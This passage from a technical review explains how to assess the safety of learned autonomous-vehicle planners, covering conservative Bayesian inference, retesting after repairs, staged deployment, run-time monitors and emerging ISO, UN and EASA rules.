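The 3/n rule does not use anything the engineer knew before the first run. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend such a prior, and the result depends heavily on it when there are few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lowest rate that is physically possible. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with those statements and reports the least favourable result. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p (where p is above ε) is at least approximately

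θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

This worst case puts all the belief in success exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above p, where doubt is easiest to reconcile with a long record without failures.

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million clean miles, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The test only has to raise her odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. If she starts out 10% confident, the test has to raise her odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

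The same formula applies to simulated runs. Suppose an assessor wants to claim a failure probability below 0.15%, and the goal is 0.0015%. She needs about 500 clean runs if she starts out 90% confident that the planner meets the goal, and about 3,500 if she starts out 10% confident.

The argument then depends mostly on the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on experience with similar systems, on failure-free simulation, or on verifying a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning. A new learned planner has little comparable history, so verifying the safety subsystem is the most convincing option. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however long the test runs.

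The method requires many more miles if a single fatality occurs. It then needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, while a Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate equally likely needs 1.15 billion. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal has the lowest possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues put at one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles, and such a car would almost certainly not have had a fatality. If the lowest possible rate were one per 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles. Because the requirement depends on this rate and nobody can measure it directly, an assessor should try several values.

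Poor records can undermine even a cautious analysis. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. A log that records only "four failures" does not show how many were dangerous. They show that attempts to use such a log conservatively can still give dangerously optimistic results. Correlated outcomes also complicate the analysis. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for them by adding an unknown probability that one failure follows another.

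### Missing perturbations and missing hazards

No formula accounts for a perturbation that the tester left out of the simulator, such as the wrong answer from a remote assistant in Austin. One remedy is to feed the software inputs that seem implausible. Koopman and Wagner describe robustness tests that combine valid and invalid values at the interfaces between components. Some of the tested systems could not handle clocks running backwards, outdated data or values that were not numbers. In their experience, such tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing has missed, though their presentation gives no failure counts.

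Another remedy is a held-out search, in which a second team chooses its own perturbations and search method without seeing the first team's results. The overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 kinds and the second finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second team found 60% of the first team's failures. If it was equally likely to find every kind, its 15 are also about 60% of the total, which would be 25. The teams found 23 between them, so about two would remain unfound. In practice, some failures are easy for everyone to find, which makes this estimate too low. The estimate also excludes failures from perturbations that neither team's simulator can produce.

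A safety constraint can be incomplete too. A test that counts only collisions would pass a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Werling and colleagues give an example from ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers who follow the standard consider potholes only if the system's definition already requires the system to respond to them, for example by slowing down. Otherwise, driving too fast over a pothole doesn't count as a malfunction, and they derive no safety requirement for it.

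Independent hazard reviews and field incidents can expose safety constraints that the tester omitted. If she has saved the trajectories of her random runs, she can compute the margin for a new constraint without rerunning them, and the 3/n rule applies to the result. She has to repeat her searches, though, because the old margin guided them. The saved runs are of no use if the new constraint involves something the simulator doesn't model, such as potholes or school buses.

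### Retesting after a repair

Engineers normally fix the failures they find and run the tests again, which Ghalan and colleagues call a test-and-patch cycle. This cycle can make a planner look much safer than it is.

Suppose a planner fails in 0.5% of random runs, and 2,000 runs produce ten failures. The engineers retrain it until those ten runs pass, then repeat all 2,000 and find no failures. If the planner has learned to handle only those ten cases, its failure probability is still about 0.5%, but the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.15%. The rule does not apply because the engineers chose the repair to make these runs pass. In 2,000 new random runs, the planner would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing no failures.

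The old failures still belong in a regression set, which engineers rerun after every change to check that no known fault has returned. They also need new random runs to measure whether the repair works more generally, and a new search to look for failures it introduced. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, for example, a planner's collisions on a benchmark fell by about half after it was retrained on 50 attacks. That is better evidence that the repair works generally than success on the same 50 attacks would be.

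New random runs do not fully solve the problem if engineers keep repairing and retesting the planner. A planner with a failure probability of 0.15% has a 5% chance of passing 2,000 runs by luck. If ten rounds of repair leave that probability unchanged, the planner has a 40% chance of passing at least one round. One correction is to divide the permitted 5% among the ten rounds, which raises the requirement from 2,000 to about 3,500 runs per round. The engineers would also have to report the failed rounds.

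Similarly, a fixed set of scenarios is no longer held out once engineers use its results to choose a repair. Simulators can generate new random inputs indefinitely, but recorded scenes and carefully designed encounters are harder to replace.

### Updates and staged deployment

After each software update, an assessor must decide how much the old evidence still supports. Zhao and colleagues analyse a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no worse, she can count all those miles towards it. If she is 99% confident, the second version needs another 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The first version needed fewer because the assessor started with 90% confidence that it met its engineering goal, and she has no such starting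 confidence in the second beyond her belief about how it compares with the first.

A longer record for the old version can even increase the miles required of the new one. The longer record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe, but it is not evidence against the update having made things worse. With 80% confidence, the miles required of the new version eventually grow with the old version's record.

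Simulated tests are practical to repeat for each version of a planner. Two thousand runs of the truck planner take about 26 hours on one machine. If the tester runs both versions on the same 2,000 random inputs and finds no case in which only the new version fails, she can say with 95% confidence that the probability of such a case is below 0.15%. This gives some support to the claim that the update did no harm, but the tests could easily miss a rarer fault.

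Staged deployment limits the damage from remaining failures. The developer releases the new version to a few vehicles and expands the fleet only as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each expansion to a conservative prediction of failure-free driving over a limited future distance. In a simpler calculation, the upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free miles is 3/n. If the true rate is within that bound and the next stage covers n/10 miles, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most 0.3. Growing from one million to ten million total miles this way would take about 24 stages.

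Other road users still bear the risk during those stages, and an early stage is too short to reveal very rare failures. A developer that updates its software every few weeks may also never finish all the stages for any one version.

### Run-time monitors and redundancy

A run-time monitor checks the planner while the vehicle operates and intervenes if a command looks unsafe. Koopman and Wagner recommend assigning all the safety requirements to a simple monitor with no machine learning. The learned planner can then make mistakes, as long as the monitor catches the dangerous ones. A car also needs a fallback that can stop it or bring it to the roadside. This takes only a few seconds, so the fallback can be much simpler than the planner.

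For the braking car, a monitor could apply the brakes at a perceived gap of 32 m, before the planner brakes at 30 m. With the usual sensor errors and brake delays, the failure probability would fall from 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10 million. But if both use the same sensor and it misses the obstacle entirely once in 1,000 runs, the monitor would not reduce that risk, because neither would brake in those runs.

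Independent sensors also reduce the test data needed. Werling and colleagues describe three sensors that trigger braking when at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. If their errors are independent, the estimated failure rate for the whole system is about 1.1 in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops. This hundredfold reduction depends on independence, which fog can undermine, as in the earlier three-sensor example.

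Testers also need to check whether the monitor's interventions are justified. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Testers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation. Monitors that brake too often can cause rear-end collisions, so testers should not count every intervention as a success.

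### Finding faults and estimating rates

Sadeghi and colleagues observe that researchers now treat searching for failing scenarios and estimating the failure probability as separate tasks. The two also need different assumptions, because a probability estimate depends on the disturbance model, while a failing run remains a failure in the simulator even if that model is wrong. An engineer can replay the run and repair the fault it reveals. AST's results on the truck planner showed that finding such a run also takes little computation.

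Searching for failures does not show when a planner is good enough. A thorough search can nearly always find some crash, and trying to eliminate every one could make the vehicle useless. Regulators and insurers usually think about risk as a rate, and an engineer who has time to fix only one of two faults needs to know which is more common.

Estimated rates depend heavily on the disturbance model, as in the braking car example. Even when an estimate's absolute value is doubtful, it can still be useful for comparing two versions of a planner, because an error in the disturbance model often affects both in a similar way. A tester can check this by comparing the versions under several plausible disturbance models.

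During development, search is usually a better use of the testing budget than random sampling. Once the design is fixed, testing the final version on a random sample supports a modest upper limit on its failure rate. The safety case should also present the searches as attempts to disprove its claims, and report their budgets, the range of perturbations they covered and whether they found deliberately planted faults. A list of repaired failures is weak evidence without those details.

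### What standards and regulators ask

ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults, such as when a camera does not detect a pedestrian. It calls for verification and validation before release and monitoring afterwards. For cars that drive without constant supervision, it suggests dividing an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues complain that the 2022 edition is vague about how to divide the risk and mentions only stochastic simulation and sensitivity analysis.

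ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that engineers have already set the targets for each component, so it does not fill this gap. UL 4600 covers the whole safety argument, and Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. On these accounts, a manufacturer with 2,000 runs without a safety violation still has to justify why that number is enough.

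The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, records that countries including China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted for a global technical regulation on 24 June. The vote does not bind them immediately, but according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start incorporating the rules into national law or explain in writing why it cannot.

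The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approvals and was not yet in force in early October 2026. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had reported in June that it would take effect in about a month.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must support that claim with simulation, track tests and road trials. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an amendment included in the June vote requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

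A working paper for the rules would let assessors request variations on the manufacturer's scenarios, including conditions at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain (text on GlobalAutoRegs). This would give assessors something close to a held-out test. Negotiators are still discussing how far virtual tests may replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. The unresolved questions include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins (GlobalAutoRegs).

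European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on trustworthy artificial intelligence in November 2025. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that a second proposal, with rules for specific areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of its guidance, dated 3 June 2026.

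The agency expects evidence, including robustness tests, that a system works safely throughout its declared operating conditions. It suggests that authorities ask whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the results connect to the safety assessment. Stress tests could answer part of the first question. The second issue of the guidance, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight. A learned planner that flies an aircraft with little or no human intervention belongs to the agency's next level, advanced automation.
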